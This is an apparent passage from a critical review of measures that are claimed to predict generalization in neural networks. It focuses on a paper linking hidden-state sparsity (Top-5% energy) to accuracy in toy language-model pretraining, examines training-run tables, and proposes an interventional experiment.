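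They also give a simple example of a measure that predicts error without causing it. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the direction of its weight vector. Its error has a provable bound that grows with the vector's length, and this bound may match the error well. But doubling the length after training leaves every prediction the same. Training produces both the length and the boundary, so the two can be related even though changing the length alone has no effect. The same is true of the norm of a language model's last hidden state.

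Later work found that even a measure's trend can depend on details of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained the image network ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing. With the Adam optimizer, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to more than 100,000 on small training sets, while the test error barely changed. At the higher rate, the path norm kept growing after the network had classified every training image correctly, but with another optimizer it slowly fell.

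Some researchers now combine measures. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) evaluated eight measures separately and found none that ranked networks consistently well across settings. In one group of networks, the best measure put only 16.2 per cent of pairs of networks in the wrong order, so a measure can work well in one setting without being a general explanation.

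Yadav measured the effective dimension of the output of 11 image networks during training and found that it began to predict final accuracy before accuracy itself had settled. At the end of training, effective dimension ranged from 1.9 to 4.2 and accuracy from 84.0 to 95.3 per cent, with a correlation of 0.98 between them. Such an early signal could help engineers abandon weak training runs. However, the networks had different architectures, which may affect both effective dimension and accuracy.

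### Sparsity in a toy pretraining run

Jin and colleagues also followed a statistic while training small language models from scratch on artificial facts. In the fact "Q1 P5 Q2", relation P5 connects entity Q1 to entity Q2, and the model has to predict Q2. Some facts follow from others by rules. For example, if one relation connects *x* to *y* and a second connects *y* to *z*, a third connects *x* to *z*. The easy test set contains facts from the training data, the medium set contains facts that follow from rules with at least three steps, and the hard set contains facts that follow from one or two steps.

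Short rules are harder here because they often allow several valid answers to the same question. Having several valid answers also makes the model less certain about its next token, and this uncertainty could account for a difference in the last hidden state. That complicates the paper's explanation that unfamiliar inputs produce sparser hidden states.

The largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, trained for 5,000 steps:

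| Training step | Top-5% energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | About 10% |
| About 1,300 | About 0.318 | Above 60% |
| 5,000 | 0.278 | About 75% |

Jin and colleagues divide the training run into two phases. During feature selection, the model strengthens the features that matter for the task and concentrates its energy in a few coordinates. During feature consolidation, it spreads what it has learned over more coordinates. On this account, dense hidden states indicate familiarity, and harder inputs stay sparser because the model has not consolidated them.

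Top-5% energy is almost the same at the start of training, when accuracy is 10 per cent, as at the end, when accuracy is 75 per cent. Both energy values are close to 0.28, the value for a long vector of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. By this measure, the trained model's hidden states are no denser than random vectors, so what the model has learned must lie in their directions. The relation between energy and accuracy also changes during training. Both rise at first, and then energy falls while accuracy rises a little further and levels off.

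Results for the separate test sets show how loosely the two are connected. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by Top-5% energy in per cent.

| Model and training step | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million parameters, step 2,000 | 85%; 27.70 | 56%; 27.70 | 44%; 27.78 |
| 1.34 billion parameters, step 1,500 | 78%; 30.28 | 57%; 30.54 | 37%; 30.84 |
| 1.34 billion parameters, step 2,500 | 81%; 29.60 | 63%; 29.75 | 38%; 30.11 |

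At each checkpoint of the larger model, harder questions have sparser hidden states. This pattern does not hold across checkpoints. Easy questions at step 1,500 have higher energy than hard questions at step 2,500 (30.28 against 30.11), yet the model answers the easy questions correctly about twice as often. In the smaller model, easy and medium questions have the same energy but differ by 29 points in accuracy.

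The usual level of energy shifts as the model learns, so a defender of the sparsity explanation could argue that only differences within one checkpoint matter. At step 2,500, however, the energies of easy and hard questions differ by just 0.51 percentage points, while the accuracies differ by 43. If differences in energy had the same effect over the whole run, the fall in energy from 31.8 to 27.8 per cent would have raised accuracy by more than 300 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears only in models with enough capacity and training, but the smaller model has a similar accuracy gap with almost no sparsity gap. Something else must therefore produce the accuracy gap there, and it could do the same in the larger model.

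The paper supports its two phases with a mathematical proof, but it does not fit this run well. The proof's first phase relies on weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, but according to the appendix, the toy models trained without it. The proof also concerns the average absolute value of a vector's coordinates. Shrinking the vector lowers this average but leaves its Top-k energy unchanged. In the proof's second phase, the growth comes from training examples that the model still gets wrong, which fits poorly with the idea that mastered inputs become dense.

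Each training step changes all the weights, and with them both energy and accuracy, so observing the run is not an intervention on sparsity. The peak in energy could also come from the learning-rate schedule. According to the appendix, the learning rate rises during the first fifth of training and then declines. In a run of 5,000 steps, it would be highest at step 1,000, shortly before energy peaks. Repeating the run with a constant learning rate would show whether the peak depends on this schedule.

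A more direct experiment would train several copies of the model from the checkpoint near step 1,300, using the same data in the same order. One copy would train normally, and the others would have a penalty or reward that keeps Top-5% energy at chosen levels between 0.28 and 0.32. If the copy held at 0.32 still reached 75 per cent accuracy, the later fall in energy would not be necessary for that accuracy. If it stayed near 60 per cent, researchers would still have to check whether the penalty or reward had slowed learning in general.
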